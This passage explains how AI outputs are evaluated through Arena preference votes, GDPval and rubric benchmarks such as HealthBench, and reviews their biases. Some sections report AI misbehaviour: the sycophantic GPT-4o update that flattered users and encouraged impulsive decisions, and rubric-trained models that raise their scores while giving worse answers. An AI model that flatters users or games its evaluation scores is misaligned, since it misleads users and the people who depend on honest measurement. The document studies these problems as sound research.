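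Most of the differences at the top are small. Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, with a rating of 1,527. The formula implies these win rates for it.

| Opponent | Rating | Expected win rate for Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 63% |
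| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 78% |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks only eighth here, although it was much more accurate than Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience. The two tests use different questions and settings, but anyone who treated either ranking as a general measure of quality would predict the other wrongly.

Ratings also have sampling error. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, usually more. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known, the 95% margin is about 22 points either way, which is wider than the gap between first and fifth place. Arena therefore publishes each model's rank with a "rank spread", the range of places the model could hold given all the models' margins.

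### What one number leaves out

Only differences between ratings affect the formula, so adding 500 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any predictions. A rating therefore only measures a model relative to other models. If two models both give a wrong answer, the more convincing one gains points. The "both bad" option records that both failed, but Arena's published code treats it as a tie, so two terrible answers affect the ratings the same way as two excellent ones.

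The rating also leaves out why voters chose an output and whether their preferences differed. A 64% win rate for A could mean that every voter slightly prefers A and picks it 64% of the time, or that 64% of voters always pick A and the other 36% always pick B. A company that could offer only one model might choose A in both cases, but in the second it would be giving more than a third of its customers the model they like less.

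Model rankings vary by topic. Jung and colleagues compared the overall ranking with the ranking in each of 53 categories. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in maths. Someone choosing a model to clean spreadsheets should therefore use the data processing ranking instead of the overall one.

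Majority preferences can run in a circle, which no set of ratings can represent. For example, if three equally large groups of voters each rank a brief, a detailed and a friendly answer to the same question in a different order, a majority could prefer the brief answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer to the friendly one, and the friendly answer to the brief one.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
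|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Brief | Detailed | Friendly |
| Group 2 | Detailed | Friendly | Brief |
| Group 3 | Friendly | Brief | Detailed |

Suppose every voter has a clear order of preference among three answers. Two-thirds prefer the brief answer to the detailed one, two-thirds prefer the detailed answer to the friendly one, and two-thirds prefer the friendly answer to the brief one. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. A reader of those ratings would wrongly conclude that voters couldn't tell the answers apart.

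### Immediate appeal

A vote may reflect at least three things. Immediate appeal is how much someone likes an output on first reading. Informed judgement is how good they would consider it after checking it with enough time and knowledge. Later benefit is how much it helps them. A clear, correct recipe does well on all three, but a flattering reply to a bad business plan may do well only on the first.

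Many Arena votes seem to reflect immediate appeal. In Jung and colleagues' data, voters picked a winner for 79% of prompts that were only a greeting, though the two replies often barely differed. When both models had answered a maths problem correctly, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time.

Tone seems to matter a lot. Arena had a Gemini model label the tone of answers from "very negative" to "very positive", and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate expected from a 100-point lead. The comparison is observational, so some of the effect may arise because models that give more positive answers are also better in other ways, or because people prefer warmth on prompts that invite it.

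Since 2024 the site's operators have tried to separate style from the rest. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that founded the site, added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Each feature enters as a relative difference. For length this is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

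which the researchers then normalise. A 20-token difference gives 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates how much each feature attracts votes and credits that part to style instead of to the model.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. The next largest was 0.031, for lists. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena later made the adjustment the default for its text leaderboard. Adjusted ratings predict which of two answers would win if both had the same length and formatting, so the win rates in the table above differ slightly from the shares of votes that real answers would get.

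The adjustment can remove too much. A solution that shows its steps is longer and may also be better for that reason, and the regression can't separate the effect of the steps on votes from the effect of the length. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposes randomised trials that would vary an answer's length or formatting without changing its content. The adjustment can also remove too little, because it covers only the features someone thought to measure, and the original four did not include tone.

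### Informed judgement

To see whether voters notice errors, Jung and colleagues looked at 2,143 votes on maths problems with definite answers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the answers, and the researchers kept only cases where the two agreed. In 23% of these, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters picked the right one 74% of the time. Votes therefore partly reflect correctness, but errors lower a model's rating surprisingly little. Suppose one model is always right, another is right 77% of the time, and voters split evenly whenever both are right. The better model would win 0.23 × 0.74 + 0.77 × 0.5 ≈ 56% of votes, a rating lead of less than 40 points. By Arena's figures, the difference between a neutral and a very cheerful tone affects the rating more than that.

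Factual claims are often harder to check than sums. In July 2026 Arena reported an audit of more than two million claims from its own comparisons. AI agents searched the web to estimate how likely each claim was to be true, and by their estimate about 87% of claims in ordinary text chats were. Models that people preferred were slightly more factual, but Arena calls preference and factuality "largely orthogonal", and most of the top models by preference lost points as factuality was given more weight. Visitors can now choose a ranking that gives factuality a weight of 25%, but Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) states that the standard ranking still uses preference alone.

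However, when Chiang and colleagues had experts judge a sample of Arena's comparisons without seeing the original votes, voters agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. But the sample compared GPT-4 Turbo with much weaker models, so many of the choices must have been easy. The models at the top of today's leaderboard are much closer together, so a voter without expertise has less basis for choosing between them.

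OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, is a better measure of informed judgement. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work such as legal briefs, engineering drawings and nursing care plans. For each task, other experts in the same occupation compare a professional's deliverable with a model's, without being told which is which, and say whether the model's is better, as good or worse. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and kept the rest private.

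The design differs from Arena's in nearly every respect that matters here.

| | Arena | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anyone who visits the site | Experts in the occupation |
| Prompts | Whatever visitors type | Tasks that professionals wrote and reviewed |
| Opponent | Another model | A professional's own work |
| Reported score | Rating relative to other models | Share of comparisons the model wins or ties |

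Comparing models with human professionals gives the score a reference point that Arena's ratings lack. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These figures count a tie as a full win, so a score of 83% doesn't mean that experts preferred the model's work in 83% of cases. If a model and a professional were evenly matched and tied a fifth of the time, the model would score 60%, and a model that tied every time would score 100%.

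Experts still respond to appearance. OpenAI noted that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on aspects of appearance such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. A neat layout may be part of the job for a consultant's slides, but the win rate doesn't show whether the figures are right. Experts also agreed with each other only about 71% of the time, so several judges are still needed. GDPval assesses a single finished deliverable from a well-specified request, which leaves out the work of finding out what a client wants.

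### Later benefit

Neither a visitor nor an expert can know, when voting, what an output will lead to. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, showed how far immediate reactions can depart from users' interests. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release.

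*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Before the release, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results.

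The case doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback, because the update combined several changes, including to how the model used memory, and OpenAI thinks they may have caused the problem together. Thumbs-up ratings also aren't pairwise choices, though the trial against the old version was close to a pairwise comparison. The case does show that users' reactions, collected in the usual way, didn't reveal a problem with a model that OpenAI judged within days to be unfit for use. The testers' unease was better evidence, but the company overruled it because it wasn't quantified.

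To measure later benefit, an evaluator would have to follow up, for instance by asking people a week later whether they followed the advice and how it went. Follow-up is slow and loses many respondents, which is probably why ratings rarely include it.

### Expectations and performance

People's opinion of a model may also depend on what they have heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. Participants first saw a web page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. For two-thirds of them, the page described a stronger or weaker model from the same family as the one they were given. Someone using GPT-3.5 might be told it was GPT-5. Everyone then used their model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

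Before starting, people who expected a stronger model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the description they were given had no significant effect on it.

The researchers then found that whether the model had met people's expectations strongly predicted changes in their impressions, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two questionnaires. So did changes in their confidence about working with it (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of their work was not a strong predictor (−0.01 and 0.11). Morabito and colleagues conclude that user evaluations, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure expectations at least as much as the model.

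The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. A measure that noisy would correlate weakly with almost anything, so the near-zero coefficients don't prove that people ignored quality. The analysis also concerns changes in impressions. Someone who was correctly told that a model was excellent, and found that it was, would think highly of it without having changed their mind. Finally, the participants knew (or thought they knew) which model they were using and rated it alone, while Arena's voters compare two unnamed models.

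The random assignment does show that what people are told about a model can change their ratings, which is a good reason to hide model names from voters. But voters may still recognise a model by its style. Arena found an advantage for models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies, which could come from such recognition or from a more consistent style across the conversation.

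### Do people have stable preferences?

Another objection is that some answers express no preference at all. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people will give an opinion on an issue they have never thought about, and a different one a few months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for similar inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of the kind companies use to train models. They found pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored on a scale of 0 to 100, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent.

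By that standard, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The paper also gives a rate of 56.4% for the median annotator in PRISM, but the pooled rate is safer to use because an annotator with only a couple of such pairs affects the median as much as one with many. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Another gave a harmfulness rating of 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

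People can give inconsistent answers and still have a preference. In PluriHarms, annotators never saw the same prompt twice, and four of the seven prompt pairs differed in meaning, so people should have scored the two prompts differently. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of scores were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

Annotators with above-median inconsistency also gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the others. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of leaving them out, but if the two halves gave similar numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would shift the overall average by only about half that.

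These results apply only partly to pairwise votes. Someone who gives a greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next may have no settled idea of what the numbers mean, but could still choose consistently between two greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues think that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. But Arena's voters picked a winner for most greetings, which suggests that pairwise votes can also record a preference where people have no stable one.

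The effect of arbitrary votes depends on whether they favour one model. If a fifth of votes were coin flips, a true win rate of 64% would appear as 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 61%, and a 100-point lead would shrink to 79 points. The order of the models would stay the same, and more votes would make the estimate more precise. Votes swayed by an answer's position, length or cheerful tone are worse because collecting more votes doesn't remove the bias. An evaluator can check for both by showing some voters the same pair again with the answers swapped.

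### Choosing which model to enter

Companies can also affect the ratings by choosing what to submit, a criticism that *The Leaderboard Illusion* made in April 2025. The study grew out of the researchers' own experience. In a passage that Willison quotes, they say that their open model, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than proprietary models. When they asked Arena about this, they learned that some companies were privately testing several variants of a model. The paper counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 open models combined had received about 30%.

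Private testing can inflate a score by luck alone. Suppose a company enters ten identical variants and each gets 1,000 votes. Their ratings will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The highest will be about 17 points too high on average, which is more than the current gap between first and third place.

Arena's operators replied that any company could test models before release, that running more tests than rivals did was not unfair to them, and that votes collected after release would correct any lucky score. New votes do correct for luck if enough come in, and since September 2025 Arena has marked such scores as preliminary until they do. But variants also differ in real ways, and new votes won't remove the advantage of picking the one voters like best. This is no fault if the score represents how much people like the released model, since selection has produced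 a more likeable one. But if the score represents general ability, selection has widened the gap between the score and the ability it is meant to measure.

Llama 4 was a clearer breach, because Meta entered a different variant from the one it released. The entered variant reached second place in April 2025, and the downloadable version later entered at 32nd. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was customised for human preference. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires companies that publish a score before release to confirm in writing that they will release the identical model.

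*The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that training on Arena data could more than double a model's win rate on similar prompts. Arena's operators objected that this result came from Arena-Hard, a separate test that uses a judge model, rather than from Arena's own votes. The size of the benefit on the real leaderboard is therefore unknown, but a company that has seen what visitors ask and choose should find it easier to please them. Arena still shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models and lets them test several variants. Its weighting stops a model's frequent appearances from distorting the ratings, but it can't offset what the company learns from them.

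Arena also sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks, and by June 2026 its business was running at $100 million a year. It has published its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation but not the private tests.

### When people's choice is the construct

Preference is the right measure for claims about what people prefer, such as which of two greetings a company's customers would rather see, which illustration readers like more, or which of two short stories they enjoy. No reference answer or test could prove their choice wrong, and any other scoring method could only predict it. That includes the models trained on past votes that Arena has used since July 2026 to produce some rankings automatically.

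When the claim is about what voters like, corrections that help with other constructs can do harm. If voters like long, cheerful answers, adjusting for length or tone removes part of what the evaluator set out to measure. Arena makes a similar point in its report on factuality, saying that rewarding style isn't wrong, since formatting and prose matter in a conversation. Hiding the names can also be a mistake. Customers of a real product know whose model they are using, so a company that wants to predict their satisfaction should show the name and treat the effect that Morabito and colleagues found as part of the result.

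Who votes and what they ask matter more for a claim about preference than for any other kind. Arena's voters chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, and nearly a third of their prompts were about programming and AI. Their votes are good evidence of what they prefer on the questions they ask. A company that makes a homework helper for teenagers would learn more by having a few hundred of its own users choose between answers to questions they had asked.

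## Rubric review: does the output meet stated criteria?

In rubric review, experts list in advance what a good output should contain and what it should avoid. This makes the reasons for a judgment explicit, whereas a preference vote records only which output someone chose. People can mark outputs against the list, but a judge model usually does it when there are thousands of criteria.

HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in May 2025, includes a question from someone whose neck hurts after leaning over a phone. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints part of its rubric. An answer earns 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 for not advising professional help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse. A reader can see from the rubric why an answer scored badly, and also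 that someone judged the texting advice to be worth two-thirds as much as the main advice.

### Calculating the score

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*). OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). Some criteria apply to only one conversation, while 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks the answer against one criterion at a time and marks each criterion as met or not met.

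Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the calculation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and

score = (points of all the criteria met) / (sum of the positive points).

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains when to seek urgent care | +8 | Yes | 8 |
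| Asks how old the child is | +5 | No | 0 |
| Explains how to keep the child hydrated | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Gives a drug dose without knowing the child's weight | −6 | Yes | −6 |

"Meeting" a negative criterion means having the fault it describes. The answer gets 6 points out of a possible 17, a score of 0.35.

Other formulas turn the same verdicts into different scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses one that awards points for avoiding each fault and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The answer above would then score 12/23, or 0.52. A blank page would score 6/23, or 0.26, because it contains no faults, whereas under HealthBench's formula it would score 0.

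Two laboratories could also publish different results from identical verdicts if they treat negative scores differently. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each answer's negative score to zero before averaging. OpenAI's code seems to do this only to the final average, judging by a note in *MeditronFO* (2026). Two answers that score −0.4 and 0.6 average 0.3 under the first method and 0.1 under the second.

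A small change in the weights can reverse the ranking of two outputs. Suppose answer A only explains when to seek urgent care, answer B asks the child's age and explains hydration, and neither gives a dose. A scores 8/17 (0.47) and B scores 9/17 (0.53). If the physician had made urgent care worth 10 points instead of 8, A would score 10/19 (0.53) and B 9/19 (0.47). Few physicians could defend choosing one of these weights over the other. *GAPS* (2025) makes a related criticism, that HealthBench gives no clear rationale for ranking one element above another. An evaluator can at least recalculate the results under several plausible sets of weights and see which rankings stay the same.

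### Writing the criteria

For *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), legal experts wrote 12,337 criteria for 649 questions about Chinese law. Each criterion had to test a single requirement, have a yes-or-no answer and make sense without the others. Together, the criteria for a question should cover the key parts of an ideal answer without testing the same point twice. Three experts worked on every question. The work cost about $154,000 for the initial 872 questions, or $177 each.

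The team then had three Qwen3 models of different sizes answer each question. If the scores clearly contradicted the order of size or barely differed, they looked for a fault in the rubric. This check catches vague criteria, but it assumes larger models give better answers. If a small model does better because it is brief, a criterion that rewards brevity will look like a mistake.

Criteria can also be wrong or out of date. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) link every criterion that states a medical claim to the passage that supports it, so outsiders can check the claim. The weights given to the criteria still depend on physicians' judgement.

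### Agreement between physicians

Reviewers can disagree even about a yes-or-no criterion. OpenAI published 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether answers met HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split in 22.5% of cases. Most cases were marked by two physicians, so pairs agreed about 77.5% of the time. But 77% of the verdicts were "met", so chance alone would produce agreement in 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36.

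OpenAI's own figures for agreement between physicians run from 55% to 75%. They are probably lower than 77.5% because OpenAI used macro-F1, which counts the rarer verdict, "not met", as heavily as "met". GPT-4.1 scored 70.9% on this measure, within the physicians' range, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 70.7% when it reran the check on a sample. GPT-4.1 therefore marks about as well as another physician, which is a modest standard because physicians often disagree.

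Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few harsh or lenient physicians would change little. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the other 81.8% was specific to the case or random. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations should therefore reduce disagreement, though these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

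Disagreement on single verdicts has less effect on a model's average score over 5,000 conversations, because random errors largely cancel out. It matters much more when someone uses the rubric to decide whether one particular answer is safe.

These figures cover only the 34 shared criteria, not the many thousands written for single conversations. Narrower criteria may be easier to mark. In Zhao and colleagues' study, physicians marking 1,296 criteria had an average kappa of 0.81 against a reference based on their colleagues' verdicts. But individual physicians' kappas ranged from only 0.48 to 0.69 for criteria on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient.

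### Item-by-item and overall marking

In item-by-item marking, which HealthBench uses, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a program adds up the points. In overall marking, the judge uses the criteria as guidance and gives a single mark, such as 7 out of 10, so it has to weigh the strengths and faults itself.

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 12,920 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. Three judge models from different companies then marked the answers of 16 systems. The table shows how many systems got the same rank from both judges in whichever pair agreed least.

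| Marking | Systems with the same rank | Average gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mark | 7 of 16 | 2.24 points |
| Item by item, all criteria | 14 of 16 | 2.22 points |
| Item by item, filtered criteria | 16 of 16 | 3.26 points |

Under overall marking, the judges still produced similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.986. But they disagreed about first place, which is often the result people care about most.

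The perfect agreement in the last row partly results from the filters, which removed 35% of the criteria based on verdicts from the same judges on the same systems. One filter dropped any criterion that the top two systems failed and the bottom system passed, which discarded evidence against the existing ranking. The safer figure is 14 out of 16.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues also present the wider gaps as a gain in the power to tell systems apart, but most of that gain comes from dividing by a smaller total. If the discarded 35% had not separated the systems at all, dropping them would have widened every gap by about 54% (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54). The actual increase was 47%.

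As with human raters, agreement between judges is evidence of reliability but not of validity. Three judges would agree perfectly if the rubric's only criterion were "the answer has more than 500 words", but their ranking would not measure helpfulness. Prosa has a less obvious version of this risk. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after reading answers from three models, including itself, and it also came first in the ranking. If the criteria favour its way of answering, all three judges will apply that bias. GPT-5.2 may well have been the best system anyway, since two of the three judges also put it first under overall marking. Malaquias Junior and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgement to future work.

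*RubricsTree* (2026) compares yes-or-no health criteria with an existing method of overall marking by measuring how closely each agrees with a panel of six human experts. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement on scores, was 0.876 for the yes-or-no criteria and 0.291 for overall marking. The two methods probably also differed in what the judge had to look for, so the split into separate items may not explain the whole difference.

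### Coverage, overlap and addition

A rubric's criteria determine what its score measures. If the fever rubric leaves out whether the advice is easy to follow, a confusing answer can score 1.0. The score is a valid measure of good advice only if the criteria cover what matters, don't accidentally count the same thing twice, and describe qualities that can sensibly be added together.

Rubrics tend to cover what an answer should mention more fully than how it could mislead, because the ways to mislead are harder to list. Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to classify 12,956 machine-written criteria. By weight, 90.2% rewarded an answer for containing something, and 8.6% checked that its claims were true or that something was absent. The criteria physicians wrote for HealthBench were more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

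Such a rubric favours long answers, which have more chances to include something on the list. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same questions, and both models' scores rose with length. For HealthBench Professional, a later test, OpenAI introduced a correction that *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives as

adjusted score = s − 0.0000294 × (length − 2,000),

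where s is the original score between 0 and 1 and length is in characters. Every 500 characters beyond 2,000 therefore cost about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. In *MeditronFO*, medical training raised a 70-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points and made its answers 1,810 characters longer. After the correction, the gain was 4.6 points. The correction is blunt, because a warning that could save someone's life costs as much per character as padding.

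*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that HealthBench's own human-written example answers did not score highly on its rubrics, another sign of a gap between the rubrics and good practice. The answers may have been hasty, or the rubrics may require more than a physician would sensibly tell someone in a single reply.

When criteria overlap, the requirement they share gets extra weight. Ravichandran and colleagues show part of a rubric for a patient with haemophilia who keeps bleeding. An answer earns 10 points if its first sentences tell the user to call for help, and loses 10 if it fails to direct the user to emergency help. Omitting the instruction therefore lowers the score by 20 points, twice what either criterion suggests. The physicians may have wanted that for an emergency, but if criteria overlap by accident, the shared requirement gets more weight than anyone intended.

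The assumption that points can be added together is the hardest to defend. In the fever example, with the original weights, answer B beat answer A although it never explained when to seek urgent care, because its two lesser points made up for the omission. Some benchmarks limit such compensation. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes a rule that gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least 10 of 30 criteria. Zhao and colleagues give no points to any answer with a safety-critical error, so if the unsafe dose counted as one, the answer that scored 0.35 would score 0. These rules better reflect how people judge medical advice, but they make the result depend heavily on a single verdict, which may be wrong.

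### A rubric in the form of a tree

A long list of criteria can also give minor topics too much weight. For example, ten small points about side effects may outweigh one about the diagnosis. Arranging the criteria in a tree prevents this.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, used trees to mark a much larger task. An AI agent reads a machine-learning paper and must reproduce its results, writing all the code from scratch. For each of 20 papers, the researchers worked with one of its authors to divide the replication into smaller and smaller parts, until an expert could check each item in under 15 minutes. This took several weeks per paper and produced 8,316 items, each of which the judge marks pass or fail. Each larger part's score is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it, and the score at the top of the tree is the replication score.

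An item's share of the final score is the product of the shares along its path. If the main experiment counts for 60% of the score and divides into three equal parts, one of which has four equal items, each of those items counts for 0.6 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 5%. Splitting one of them into ten equal items would make each new item count for 0.5% and leave the main experiment at 60%.

Some items are met if the code looks right, some if it ran, and others if the results match the paper. Matching results would be enough to establish a replication, but Starace and colleagues wanted to give credit for partial progress. An agent could therefore score 20% for plausible code alone, without reproducing any results. A cheaper version of the test marks only the code. OpenAI's o1, by now an old model, scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full one with the same set-up. Its scores on the two versions had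 a correlation of only 0.48 across attempts, so the code-only version is a poor substitute for the full one.

The tree sets how much each branch counts, but the branch scores are still added together. Excellent work on minor experiments can therefore make up for failure on the main one, as far as the weights allow.

### Machine-written rubrics

Expert rubrics are expensive, so many developers ask a model to write them. In October 2026, Tkachenko and colleagues tested how well the results match expert rubrics. Their system, Rubricon, works in three stages:

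1. A model writes five draft rubrics for a question. The system keeps the draft that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's.
2. It looks for gaps, partly by generating flawed answers that the rubric might miss, and adds criteria to catch them.
3. It removes criteria that the weak model passes clearly more often than the strong one, and those that an evasive answer could satisfy.

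To test a rubric, the researchers scored eight models' answers to each question, once with Rubricon's criteria and once with the experts', then compared the two rankings. The average rank correlation over four benchmarks was 0.428, up from 0.393 for the best earlier method. It was 0.516 on professional questions in finance and law and 0.388 on HealthBench. A correlation of 0.428 means the two rubrics put roughly 65% of pairs of answers in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

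Two experts who wrote rubrics independently would also disagree, so a correlation of 1 is an unrealistic standard. Errors on individual questions may also partly cancel out when an evaluator averages over hundreds of questions. However, these machine-written rubrics are a weak substitute for expert ones when an evaluator is judging individual answers.

Rubricon also matched human preferences on only 59.8% of pairs, even after the researchers excluded pairs with similar scores. The test set deliberately includes difficult pairs, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary ones. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the rubrics. This would still save much of the cost of writing them from scratch.

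### Higher scores and worse answers

Developers also use rubrics to train models. The model writes answers, a judge model scores them against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the rubric doesn't fully match real quality, training can raise scores without improving the answers.

Some of the exploitation comes from marking errors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then checked the criteria that the judge newly credited the model with meeting. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% later. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

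Even with the better judge, training lowered some aspects of answer quality that the rubric did not capture. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong models compare answers from before and after this training. These models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's HealthBench score kept rising throughout, so a rubric written by other people also missed the decline.

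*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that rubric scores can rise while answers get worse, largely because points are added up across criteria. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two parts of HealthBench. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case.

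Cutting the answers by 42% did not help, so length was not the main cause. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit only when a model met a whole group, recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge mark the full list at once recovered nearly 40%. Marking the full list at once did better here than marking item by item, although it was less reliable in Prosa. A judge that weighs the whole answer may agree less with other judges but be harder to satisfy with many minor points.

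Training with a rubric does not always cause this damage. After similar training on writing tasks, judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one judge preferred the original model in 1.2% of comparisons and another in 90.3%, so judging without a rubric is not reliable either. Both studies trained small models and relied on judge models for these comparisons, so they do not show how people would rate the answers or how much the problem affects the largest models. Still, they show that a higher rubric score after rubric training is not proof of better answers.

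*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also presents a way to spot the problem before training, by editing answers and recording how the rubric score changes. In answers to 300 clinical cases, naming an extra relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An evaluator can run the same check on any rubric with a few good answers. If removing the advice that matters most barely lowers the score, the rubric needs different weights or a rule that withholds credit when that advice is missing.

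## Rubrics and preferences applied to the same work

Suppose most lawyers prefer memo A to memo B, but B scores higher on a rubric. More votes or more rubric scores can't settle which memo is better, because the two methods define "better" differently. Under voting, the better memo is the one more people choose, while under the rubric it is the one that earns more points against the criteria. Using either method to settle the disagreement would assume that its definition is the right one.

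### Three indirect tests

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways around this problem. Researchers can compare how well raters agree under each method, check the results against an outside standard, or test whether each method detects outputs deliberately made better or worse.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by choosing between pairs. The experts agreed more in their choices than in their ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the experts rank the paintings identically, was 0.795 for the choices and 0.697 for the ratings. Agreement was still higher for the choices when the researchers used the same number of judgements for both methods. However, the ratings were overall marks for qualities such as composition, so this is only indirect evidence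 about rubrics with specific criteria.

Agreement also depends on what people are judging. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts compared research reports from six AI systems, and two experts gave the same verdict on only 55% of pairs. Agreement was substantially higher among three systems of clearly different quality. Even perfect agreement would be evidence only that the judgments are reliable, not that they measure what they are meant to measure.

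An outside standard could be exam marks or answers already known to be right or wrong, but these are hard to find for professional work. A researcher could check which of two legal briefs won its case, but a strong brief can lose because of the facts or the judge.

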